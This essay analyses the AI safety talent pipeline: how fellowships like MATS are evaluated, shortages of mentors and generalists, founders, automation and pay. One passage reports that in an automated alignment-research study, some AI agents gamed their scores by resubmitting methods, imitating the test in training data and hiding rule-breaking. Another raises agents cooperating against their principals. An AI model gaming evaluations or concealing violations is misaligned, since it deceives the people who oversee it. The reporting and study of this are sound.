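Thirty per cent also said that they would have taken part without a stipend. This may mean that MATS could spend less on stipends. It may also mean that people this determined would probably have entered the field anyway, in which case MATS had less effect on their careers.

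MATS published its response rate. In 2026 an outside evaluator checked 17 talent programmes, including MATS, SPAR, the Anthropic Fellows Program and Astra, and found that only two had done so. None had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected, although nearly all have those applicants' scores and email addresses.

The comparison suggested earlier for BlueDot, between applicants just above and just below the cutoff, would suit these fellowships too. Economists call the full version a regression discontinuity design. If applicants with 69 and 71 points are much the same, and everyone with 70 or more gets a place, then a jump in later career outcomes at 70 points was probably caused by the programme. Although noisy selection is bad for applicants, it helps this comparison by making people on either side of the cutoff more alike.

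At MATS, the mentors' rankings would give a better comparison than the score, which mostly decides who reaches the mentors. A person who barely passes that stage has very little chance of an offer. In summer 2026 the mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on the waiting list. For each mentor, a researcher could compare the lowest-ranked person with an offer and the highest-ranked person who never got one. Eighteen months after the decision, the researcher could use public profiles and papers to find out who was working full-time on AI safety, when they had started and what they had published. The person recording this should not know who had been a fellow, and MATS should fix the definitions before anyone sees the results. MATS would also need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

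With 60 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points or more, such as 73 per cent of fellows in the field against 48 per cent of the others. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 375 people in each group. One cohort is too small unless the effect is very large, so the programmes would have to pool data across several years or with each other.

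Some people who miss out on MATS go to Astra or LASR Labs, so the study would measure the benefit of MATS over the next-best option rather than over no programme. It would provide little evidence about the strongest fellows, who were never close to the admission cutoff. They are also the most likely to have succeeded without the programme, so it may not be them it helps most. And if a fellow gets a job that an applicant who narrowly missed out would otherwise have had, the study would show a large benefit even though the field had not gained a researcher.

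A lottery among borderline applicants would give cleaner results. MATS has objected that its mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they mentor, that the most important outcomes take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that it can't risk a weaker cohort when powerful AI is perhaps only a few years away. The first objection is serious and practical. The last is hard to reconcile with how little can be learned from the scores of applicants near the cutoff. None of the three is a reason not to look up what past applicants are doing now.

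MATS also says that Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's impact in depth and never released the results. Publishing them would be the quickest way to improve the evidence, since the work is already done. The results still might not settle whether employers would have found someone else just as good. To learn that, somebody has to ask employers, ideally when they hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the person they chose had not applied.

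## What employers cannot find: mentors, managers and founders

MATS has twice asked employers which people they struggle to find. For the first study, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts in the winter and spring of 2024. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. John Teichman held another 23 interviews for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, mostly with founders and with leaders of teams and programmes. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is a shorter summary of talks with more than ten hiring managers.

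All three sources report impressions. MATS chose which organisations to approach, and it describes the views that seemed common without saying how many people held each one. Neither of its studies covers governance in much detail, and it held fewer interviews in that area. MATS and BlueDot also train the people these employers might hire. MATS ends its 2025 report by asking for donations, and BlueDot ends its article by recommending its own course. But they have less to gain from reporting a shortage of mentors, because a larger supply of junior researchers doesn't fix it. That makes MATS's main finding in 2025 a little more credible.

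### Three types of worker

MATS began its 2024 study to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders. It found the claim partly true, mostly for medium-sized organisations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than original ideas. MATS divided workers into three types to describe what employers wanted.

Connectors link theory to experiment and create new research agendas. Iterators run experiments quickly on existing agendas and use each result to choose the next experiment. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. MATS says that the types are loose and that experienced people often fit more than one.

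| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies had long backlogs of experiments that an experienced Iterator could start on immediately. Most small groups had formed around one Connector's idea and needed people to pursue it, so they had little use for a second Connector. One interviewee complained about the number of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't good. As a group approached 20 staff, its founders could no longer manage everyone themselves and began looking for Amplifiers.

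A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that the ranking was wrong for that team, which considered managers its most important hires and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. One of the study's authors answered that each manager lets a team hire 5 to 10 more Iterators. A team can therefore need a manager most urgently and still need more Iterators than managers overall. Many interviewees had asked for a mixture, such as 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

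An employer who ranks managers first might want one manager and eight researchers. A training programme that followed the table and trained mostly managers would then produce far too many of them.

Other readers objected that the study measured which jobs existed rather than what the alignment problem requires. If most of the field were working on the wrong questions, its employers would still ask for more people to work on them. MATS accepted the distinction and changed the study's title.

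The three types also take very different amounts of time to develop. A fellowship can produce a useful Iterator fairly quickly by giving a technically able person a problem and some support. Amplifiers mostly learn by managing people in ordinary jobs. Connectors may produce almost nothing for years, and they need long conversations with busy experts. In 2024 MATS decided to select mainly Iterators, which was sensible given what employers were asking for.

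By late 2025, employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over routine experiments. MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, but when asked, it said that the types still seemed sound, although the AI companies now wanted something closer to a mixture of Connector and Iterator. A student who began training as an Iterator in 2024 because of those findings might reach the job market just as demand shifts.

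### Why few mentors means few jobs

According to the 2025 study, many technical organisations can't grow because they have too few senior people to supervise new staff. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of mentoring falls, even if the organisation has money for more salaries. Employers therefore look for people who can choose their own questions and work with little help. BlueDot's contacts similarly found it hardest to recruit people who could lead work independently and cared a great deal about the risks from AI.

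An employer with no time to supervise has to avoid bad hires, and it is hard to judge from a CV whether someone can work alone. Employers most trust their own experience of working with the person, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. MATS found that this counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A professor's letter is worth little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

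Junior researchers need a job to learn to work independently, but to get one they need to have worked with someone well known. Fellowships provide a few months of both, but most applicants don't get in. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* calls it a failure of the job market when people who have the skills and want to do the work can't find a role.

This account makes sense, but interviews alone can't establish it. Almost any employer would prefer an experienced person who needs no supervision to a beginner who does, even if mentors were plentiful. Better evidence would be a list of organisations that had money and suitable applicants for junior posts but left the posts empty because no one could supervise new staff. The 2025 study also found that some large organisations had enough supervisors to take on more people but couldn't do so because of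 internal limits on headcount.

Outside training also cannot prepare people for every safety job. At the largest AI companies, some staff test new safety methods and others build those methods into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. The product work requires years of software engineering and knowledge of the company's own systems, so the companies mostly fill those jobs from inside. In governance, interviewees said many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, including which agencies exist and how a legislature makes policy. People learn much of this only by working in government.

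Some employers found three-month fellowships too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of about four weeks, which would let them test four or five times as many people but would leave little time for research. Employers also suggested that mentors assess each fellow on a standard form, with separate sections for research taste (the ability to pick promising questions and scope them without constant guidance), speed, communication and independence. They proposed that technical fellows practice working in large shared codebases and that policy fellows do placements in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks.

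Most of these changes would help employers choose better people. They would do much less to increase the number of mentors, and longer assessments would take more of mentors' time.

### How fast the supply of mentors can grow

An invented example shows how slowly a field grows if it has to train its own supervisors. Suppose that 300 senior researchers each supervise two juniors, and that each junior needs four years of supervision. There are 600 supervised places, and 150 of them open up each year as people finish. If a quarter of those who finish become seniors, the field gains 37 or 38 seniors a year, or 12.5 per cent of 300:

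300 × 2 ÷ 4 × 0.25 = 37.5

Each new senior can also supervise two juniors, which adds about 75 openings in the first year and brings the total to 225. By comparison, the field's fellowships expect to train more than 2,000 people a year.

The growth rate soon falls below 12.5 per cent, because the juniors whom the new seniors take on need four years of their own. For the first four years the field keeps adding 37 or 38 seniors a year, and it ends with 450. Over the long run, the average rate is:

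annual growth = (1 + juniors per senior × share who become senior)^(1 ÷ years of training) − 1

With two juniors, a one-in-four success rate and four years of training, this comes to 10.7 per cent. The table shows how the figure changes under different assumptions.

| Juniors per senior | Share who become senior | Years of training | Annual growth in seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 4 | 10.7% |
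| 3 | 1 in 4 | 4 | 15.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 4 | 10.7% |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 4 | 18.9% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 2 | 22.5% |

Giving each mentor a third junior helps only if the juniors still learn as much. If dividing the mentor's attention further lowers the success rate from one in four to one in six, the same number of juniors succeed as before and more fail. Halving the training time has the largest effect in the table. It may also be the most realistic change, because AI safety is so young that some people lead teams within a few years of entering it.

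Ryan Kidd of MATS has put the growth in people doing AI safety research at about 25 per cent a year. If the number of juniors grew at that rate while the number of seniors grew at 10.7 per cent, the number of juniors per senior would rise from two to 3.7 within five years. Supervision would become scarcer for employers every year, even though the number of supervisors was rising. Nobody has measured the actual ratio or the growth rates of the two groups, and the example leaves out seniors who retire, leave the field or arrive from elsewhere. Experienced arrivals would help most, since they wouldn't need four years of a senior's time.

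### Managers and other generalists

Good managers could let each senior supervise more juniors. At MATS, for example, research managers take over some of the planning from mentors, and MATS describes them as Amplifiers. If managers took over enough of this work for each of the 300 mentors to take a third junior without teaching any of them less, the field would gain 300 places. Kidd told Into AI Safety that finding more Amplifiers was the low-hanging fruit of field-building.

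In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation claimed more broadly that generalists of all sorts are harder to find than researchers. Generalists run programmes, operations or organisations instead of doing research. The two organisations had spoken to about 30 senior leaders over six months and had hired people themselves. They say a generalist vacancy often attracts zero to five suitable applicants, compared with dozens for a research post.

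These figures are anecdotal and come from an announcement of a programme to train generalists. They are also less alarming than they sound, because an employer with one vacancy needs only one suitable person. Three would be enough if they were not also applying elsewhere. But if ten such employers each see the same three good applicants, they can fill only three of their ten posts. To tell which is happening, we would need to know how many posts stayed empty and for how long.

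How scarce generalists are also depends on what employers require. Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard ops", such as finance and law, from "soft ops", such as running a fellowship. They think outside professionals can do hard ops without knowing the field, but that people doing soft ops need to know it well and share its aims. The 2024 MATS study, however, found plenty of potential Amplifiers in the general job market, and found that organisations often did well when they hired people with little experience of AI safety. It also found that too few were entering the field. If employers insist on long familiarity with the field, generalists will be scarce, because until recently few programmes offered them a way to gain it.

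Chris Clay, who counted the alumni of nine fellowships, argues that the pipeline causes the shortage. He found more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people other than researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2 per cent of applicants. Newcomers see research as the obvious way in, so they try to become researchers. Someone better at research than 94 per cent of applicants may narrowly miss a fellowship, though they might have been better than 99 per cent at advocacy or government work. Those who do get in gain contacts and a reputation that later help them get management jobs, even if managing is only their second-best skill.

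Clay compares two candidates for a senior management post. One attended MATS, became a researcher and was promoted to manage other researchers. The other has a business degree, spent years managing people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay thinks many employers would wrongly prefer the first because that person looks more committed.

A commenter who had done a lot of hiring said they would prefer the first candidate for a different reason. They could teach a researcher to be an adequate manager, and had done so, but they couldn't teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set research priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical staff, all of whom dropped out. This argument is good for a post that involves deciding which experiments to run, but weak for organising conferences, recruiting staff or managing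 budgets, where technical knowledge matters less and ten years of practice matters more.

Employers also hesitate to let beginners practise on operations, because a junior manager who mishandles payroll or a visa application can damage the whole organisation, whereas a junior researcher's failed project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Employers therefore want operations managers with a track record, which beginners have nowhere to acquire.

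Kairos and Constellation designed the Generator Residency to give them that record. It was to bring 15 to 30 people to Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026, on $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents would spend the first few weeks meeting people in the field and developing a proposal, then carry it out alone or in a small group. Suggested projects included a conference, a fund to pay for independent researchers' computing, and a recruiting system that several small organisations could share. Experienced staff from groups such as Redwood Research and METR would mentor the residents, some of whom could continue for another three months.

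The organisers hoped to place most of the residents who wanted jobs within a year of the programme's end. If all 15 to 30 residents looked for jobs and just over half found one, the residency would supply roughly 8 to 16 generalists. Kairos and Constellation estimate that existing programmes lead to only 5 to 10 such hires a year in field-building, so even modest success would make a noticeable difference.

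Constellation was still introducing the residency on its home page in September 2026. Neither organiser appears to have published results since, and they have until August 2027 to place people. The most useful result would be how many residents filled posts that employers had been trying to fill for some time. If those employers had turned away equally good applicants from outside the residency, it would mainly have given its graduates a more familiar name to put on their CVs.

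### Founders

A survey of employers can't easily detect a shortage of founders, because it only reaches organisations that already exist. One reader of the 2024 study said that asking current groups how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. One of the study's authors replied that they had deliberately written little about founding new organisations.

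In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd argues that the field needs more training programmes and more organisations to employ the people who want to join. He wants the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in eight years, which would take growth of 33 to 78 per cent a year. The number of people working in research was growing by only 25 per cent a year, while applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50 per cent and applications from would-be fellows even faster. Kidd wrote the essay with ChatGPT and describes it as a lot of "hot takes" with too little evidence. He also acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he is a founder himself.

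Kidd thinks the field discourages founders in several ways. Researchers get more status than founders, often better pay, and easier access to offices where they can meet advisers. Starting an organisation requires taking risks, and people who worry about catastrophes tend to be cautious. Grantmakers have also sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, which makes founding one less attractive.

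A commenter with experience at the Long-Term Future Fund agreed that more people should start organisations but found Kidd's arguments weak. If the aim were simply to employ more people, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other large groups could hire many, though the commenter thought the results might be bad. A safety nonprofit can keep doing useless research for as long as its funders like it, whereas an ordinary start-up that makes something useless runs out of customers. A nonprofit's founder therefore needs unusually good judgement about which problems matter, and the commenter thought people best develop and demonstrate this by writing about those problems in public. Without that judgement, young founders would probably end up selling training environments to AI companies.

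Kidd replied that he knew of only two companies of that sort with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The commenter expected many more such companies soon, because the business had only just become profitable, and offered to bet on it. Kidd's numbers don't settle much, because an organisation can sincerely promote safety without achieving anything, and neither he nor the commenter had counted how many of the 150 had done something useful.

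They also disagreed about whether rapid growth lowers standards. Kidd said that programmes can reject weak applicants, and that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025 while coding scores and mentors' ratings rose. The commenter answered that as places become more valuable, people work harder at looking suitable, and that one would expect the acceptance rate to fall in that case. He claimed that half of recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd believed this was wrong but agreed that fellows spend more time on experiments and less on strategy than three years earlier.

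Both may be describing the same change. Fellows may have become better at machine learning and less interested in the field's larger questions, since MATS chose to select more Iterators. Kidd himself thinks Connectors are now a smaller share of each cohort, although their number has grown with the programme. This shift would suit companies with a backlog of experiments, but it would make the programme worse at producing founders, who have to decide what their organisation is for.

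A new organisation also doesn't necessarily ease the shortage of mentors. If its founder leaves a job supervising two juniors and then supervises two others, the field has the same number of places and more administration. The field gains when the founder starts leading people sooner than an existing employer would have allowed, as Hobbhahn did in going from MATS fellow to head of Apollo. It also gains if the organisation attracts senior people who would not otherwise have worked on safety.

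There is no good data on how many AI safety organisations start each year, how many survive or how many promising founders fail to get support. An incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) could publish how many applicants met its standard and why the others did not. If it had more good founders than it could support, the field would need more money or advisers to help them, while empty places would strengthen Kidd's case.

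### What automation changes

Employers told MATS in 2025 that they expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They expected to need more people with research taste and strategic judgement, people who work well with others, and people who can direct AI systems. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features by themselves.

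So far, AI coding tools have helped senior engineers more than junior ones. Interviewees said that an experienced engineer notices when an AI system has designed a program badly and tells it what to fix. A beginner often accepts the bad design, and someone has to rewrite the program later. By making code easier to produce, these tools can make people who can judge it more valuable.

Anthropic's alignment researchers tried automation for a related reason. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Their AI agents did better than human researchers at working out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

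In August 2026 a second study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the approach on a wider range of problems. The researchers asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and following harmful instructions. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

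The score for each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a model's score from 40 to 70 out of 100 would close half the gap to a perfect score. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve even one score. A separate check rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

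For comparison, Anthropic paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose their own methods, with up to eight hours per idea. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (two and a half years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so, at about $4 an hour each. If all five ran throughout, that comes to roughly $130, excluding the cost of the computers that trained the models, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's idea.

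The humans could not test and improve their ideas, though, while the agents could learn from dozens of attempts. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. First attempts were also at a severe disadvantage, because a method that failed one test scored zero however well it did on the others. For three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. A researcher who had seen the scores might have fixed some of these ideas in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison, but read the results as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for humans to refine.

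They started another 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results, which suggests that an experienced researcher may add little by proposing a method for this kind of problem. The comparison is weaker evidence about the value of experienced researchers in general, because humans had already decided which behaviours to correct, how to measure them and what counted as cheating.

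Some agents cheated, and the team excluded the 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs (about 38) that a monitoring system flagged. Some agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had built training data to imitate the test or hidden that they had broken a rule. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is fairer because it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" and notes that the tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

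Much of alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI agents help humans align the next, more capable generation of agents. Even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, they may produce convincing research with a systematic error that neither they nor the humans notice. The developers would then wrongly believe that the new system was safe. When a task has no clear score, catching such errors requires someone who can tell that a persuasive argument is wrong, which few beginners can do.

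Automation may reduce the need for people who run well-defined experiments sooner than it reduces the need for people who choose the questions and check the answers. That would make mentors scarcer at first, because the same senior researchers would have to supervise juniors and check many machine-generated results. Kairos and Constellation suggest that research may be automated sooner than most other work in the field, which would strengthen the case for training generalists. They offer no evidence on the timing, and some of the recruiting and planning that generalists do may also be easy to automate.

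Employers who replace juniors with agents could also leave the field short of seniors later. In the earlier example, if each senior supervised one junior instead of two and used agents for the rest of the work, the number of seniors would grow by 5.7 per cent a year instead of 10.7. Each employer would save money immediately, but the whole field would have fewer seniors to hire from four years later. The loss would be smaller if agents also shortened the training. That is possible, because a junior who can run 20 experiments in the time that one used to take has more chances to learn which questions were worth asking. But someone who accepts whatever the agent produces may run all 20 and learn very little. Fellowships could train people to check agents' work by giving them agent-written studies with planted mistakes and recording how many they find.

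## Recruiting experienced people, and what higher pay can buy

A researcher who has already led a team in another field can start supervising people in AI safety much sooner than a graduate can. The invented field with 300 seniors trains 37 or 38 new ones a year, so 30 such arrivals each year would nearly double the supply of new seniors. But the standard route, an online course followed by a competitive fellowship, suits students and recent graduates. A professor who runs a laboratory is unlikely to take it.

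### Asking specialists instead of waiting for them

Many funders publish a call and wait for applications. *Industrializing a small field* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this "pull" and recommends "push" instead. With push, a funder would decide what research the field needs, find people who already do similar work, and ask what they would need in order to switch.

The essay's model is Vannevar Bush, who organised American science during the Second World War. He got money and authority from President Roosevelt and personally recruited a handful of scientific leaders, including the presidents of MIT and Harvard, to mobilise the country's physicists. Important findings could still be ignored if nobody pushed them. When British scientists worked out that an atomic bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium rather than tons, they sent a report to the head of the American uranium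 committee, who locked it in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to the United States to press the case in person.

The author's example from AI safety concerns verification, which would let rival countries or companies check that each is keeping to an agreement about AI. Researchers who design such checks have borrowed an idea from two cryptographers, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Their "covert adversary" is willing to cheat, but only if the chance of getting caught is low enough. In the simplest case, cheating pays when:

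(1 − chance of getting caught) × gain from cheating > chance of getting caught × cost of exposure

If a country would lose nine times as much by being caught cheating as it would gain by getting away with it, a check that catches more than 10 per cent of cheating is enough to deter it. Such a check may be far easier to build than one that makes cheating impossible.

The author found no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered Aumann or Lindell money to do more of this work. That is weak evidence of neglect, since a funder may have asked privately and been turned down. The author also notes that the UK's Alignment Project funds cryptographers, though only one of the grants is explicitly for verification.

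Bush had advantages that a foundation lacks. He had a president behind him, his country was soon at war, and the people he recruited already ran large institutions. A foundation can only offer money, and the professors it tries to recruit may be happy with their current work. Approaching them one at a time also takes grantmakers' time.

The best reason to try recruiting specialists is that one may bring a whole research group. Suppose a funder approaches 20 professors and two agree to move, each with five doctoral students. The field gains 12 researchers, and the ten students already have supervisors. If it hired 12 beginners instead, it would need four mentors, each taking three beginners. The professors would still need someone to explain which problems matter for safety, but that takes less time than teaching a beginner to do research.

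### Offers to professors, engineers and mathematicians

Anthropic took applications until 22 November 2026 for a residency aimed at people who have led ambitious technical work in other fields. Anthropic invites professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level (very senior) engineers, and applicants do not need a background in machine learning. Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months and earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which is roughly $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks or $175,000 to $250,000 for six months. Each resident also gets an Anthropic mentor, time for private study and a computing budget.

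Anthropic reasons that, as AI models improve, research depends more on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields are often good at this already. That matches what employers told MATS about the growing value of Connectors. But residents will work on problems outlined by Anthropic's researchers, which gives them less chance to show the skill Anthropic says it wants. Each resident also takes up a mentor's time before adding to the supply of mentors.

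Companies have recruited people from other fields before. When OpenAI announced a residency that began in 2022, it said its earlier mentoring programmes had led to more than 20 full-time hires in three years, or one in six of its technical staff. The residency was for engineers and for scientists such as physicists and neuroscientists, and by 2023 it paid $17,500 a month. The record of these recruits is good evidence that a capable scientist can change fields within months, but because they went into AI research in general, it doesn't show how many would choose safety.

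MATS opened its own residency in August 2026, for up to 30 people a year. One track is for professors, policy researchers and senior industry researchers who are already established and need time to redirect their work. Residents stay for 6 to 24 months, so the residency is better suited than a twelve-week fellowship to the slow theoretical work that fellowships tend to neglect. MATS also supports founders and offers two-year staff posts to people who want to develop an independent agenda.

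Researchers can also be invited into the field without being offered a job. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) says he wants to recruit mathematicians. He arranges the paper by branch of mathematics so that readers can find their own, and ends each section with at least one open problem that needs no experience of AI safety. An online repository gives the full context for each problem and accepts solutions.

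One of the problems comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots seem unable to cooperate, because each must first prove that the other will.

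They do cooperate. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each program will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. The formal system they search in can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system of this kind that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" also proves φ. So both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so Levine asks how many symbols long the proofs must be before two such programs cooperate. He suggests starting with a pair of simple programs and tabulating the shortest search limit that works. The answer matters for safety because AI agents that can read each other's code might cooperate in ways that people can't, including against the people they work for.

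A mathematician with a university post can start on this tomorrow without a grant or a mentor, so the invitation avoids the field's main constraint. But nobody is responsible for what happens next. A reader might solve one problem and return to number theory, or produce an elegant theorem that no AI developer ever uses. A useful measure would be how many people send in solutions and how many are still working on safety two years later.

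*PIBBSS research residency 2026* describes a residency in which PIBBSS and Iliad, two organisations that support alignment research, offer mathematicians six weeks with a mentor to turn their existing expertise into a research proposal. Iliad then helps them apply for funding, in some cases to start new research groups.

### What happens to experienced people who apply

Many experienced people are already trying to get into AI safety. A 2026 interview study covered 18 professionals making serious efforts to join the field, along with 7 organisation leaders and talent specialists. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, government, health care and operations. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs.

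Most of the interviewees joined the study after reading the interviewers' previous article about problems in the talent pipeline, so people who had had a bad experience were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. So although the study can identify problems, it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

One person applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another finished weeks of tests and then met a final interviewer who didn't know about their earlier work. Nine people had no idea which signs of ability employers were looking for. Seven could no longer justify continuing, and five had started their own projects or businesses after months of applications.

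Employers described the same problem. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Estimates of the time spent on each candidate at the first stage ran from 30 seconds to five minutes. At five minutes each, 670 applications take about 56 hours to read, which helps explain why employers look for shortcuts. Five of the people involved in hiring described questions that were supposed to be about values but tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. A lawyer with 20 years' experience could easily fail questions that a student with a year in a university club would pass.

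Employers have reasons to distrust CVs. Some applicants had used AI to tailor theirs so closely to the job advert that they couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. One organisation found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. These cases suggest giving more applicants a short, realistic task early on and asking fewer questions about the community.

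One interviewee suggested copying the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government program. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment, and those who passed could apply to any federal agency for a two-year paid position to find out whether the work suited them. A shared test would save applicants a lot of time. But AI safety has many employers with different needs, and a shared test that misjudged someone would shut that person out of every employer at once.

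A manager in the study usually saw at least 20 applicants per round who immediately looked qualified, while Kairos and Constellation reported five or fewer suitable applicants for many vacancies outside research. Both reports could be right if most of the 20 do badly in later tests, or if the reports were based on different standards. But if the 20 are suitable, a higher salary would mainly bring in more applications to read.

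### A shortage at a given wage

To an economist, a shortage exists when employers want to hire more people at the going wage than are willing to work for it. An employer who can't find anyone at $150,000 might find several at $250,000. If wages can rise, they should do so until the number of posts matches the number of people willing to fill them. A shortage that lasts for years may therefore mean that employers can't or won't pay more, or that the supply of workers takes a long time to respond.

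By this definition, AI safety can have a surplus of junior researchers and a shortage of senior ones at the same time. In an invented example, a group of nonprofits wants to hire experienced researchers. With each $25,000 rise in salary, ten more people would accept a post and the nonprofits would offer ten fewer posts.

| Salary | Posts they would fill | People who would accept | People hired | Annual pay bill |
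|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 100 | 60 | 60 | $9m |
| $175,000 | 90 | 70 | 70 | $12.25m |
| $200,000 | 80 | 80 | 80 | $16m |

At $200,000 the shortage is gone, but the nonprofits have filled only 20 of their original 40 vacancies. They dropped the other 20 because the work was not worth the higher salary. Their pay bill has risen by $7 million, or $350,000 for each extra person, because the 60 existing employees got raises too.

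The cost of each researcher added to the field depends on where those 20 people came from. If they all came from outside AI safety, the field has gained 20 researchers. If 15 came from other safety organisations, it has gained five, at $1.4 million each.

Raising pay works less well for mentors in the short term. Suppose that only 60 people can do the job this year, whatever it pays. Salaries then rise until, at $250,000, the nonprofits want to hire only 60 people. They spend another $6 million a year and get the same mentors. The raises may persuade some of the 60 to stay in the field and encourage others to train, but the new mentors will not be ready for years. Until then, the money would do more good if spent on managers who free up mentors' time, or on attracting people from other fields who can already lead research.

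Funders can also choose problems that need less scarce expertise. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas, partly on how much progress an extra $10 million could buy in two years. Of the 53 respondents, 52 named at least one area that was both important and likely to advance with that much money. Eight areas, including protecting models from theft and understanding their internal reasoning, were important but probably needed more money and time.

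O'Brien and colleagues also name a shortage of skilled researchers as a bottleneck and recommend targeted talent programmes. But the shortage was part of their reason for doing the survey, not something they measured. Their response rate was about 10 per cent, and some of the top-ranked areas had only three or four ratings, so the order of the list is unreliable. The list still gives some reason to think that money can help before the field has more people.

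### What employers pay

| Post | Pay | Equivalent for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Generator resident (Kairos and Constellation) | $6,000 a month plus housing and travel | $72,000 |
| Anthropic safety fellow | $3,850 a week | $200,000 |
| Anthropic research post asking for some knowledge of safety research | Salary before equity | $315,000–$340,000 |
| Anthropic fellow working on Claude's reasoning | $100,000–$167,000 for four months | $300,000–$500,000 |
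| Anthropic resident | Six weeks to six months | $350,000–$500,000 |

These posts need very different levels of experience, so differences between employers don't fully explain the pay gaps. The salary for the research post comes from an advert Anthropic was running in January 2026. A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account of his move to Anthropic put the company's total offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. If that figure covers similar jobs, roughly two-fifths of the pay is equity and other extras.

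The same commenter compared this with Open Philanthropy, where the fifth-highest-paid employee on its public tax return for 2023 earned about $184,000, but withdrew the claim after another reader pointed out that the return left out many staff, who worked for a separate company. A fair comparison would need the full pay, including equity, of people with similar experience at companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Job adverts alone would understate the gap because they usually leave out the value of equity.

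No nonprofit can match the highest pay offered to top researchers. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, some companies have offered leading AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Nonprofits have to rely on people who will accept much less because they think the work matters more or want the freedom to criticise the companies. A raise from $150,000 to $200,000 may persuade a researcher supporting two children in an expensive city to stay, but it won't win over someone with an offer of $5 million.

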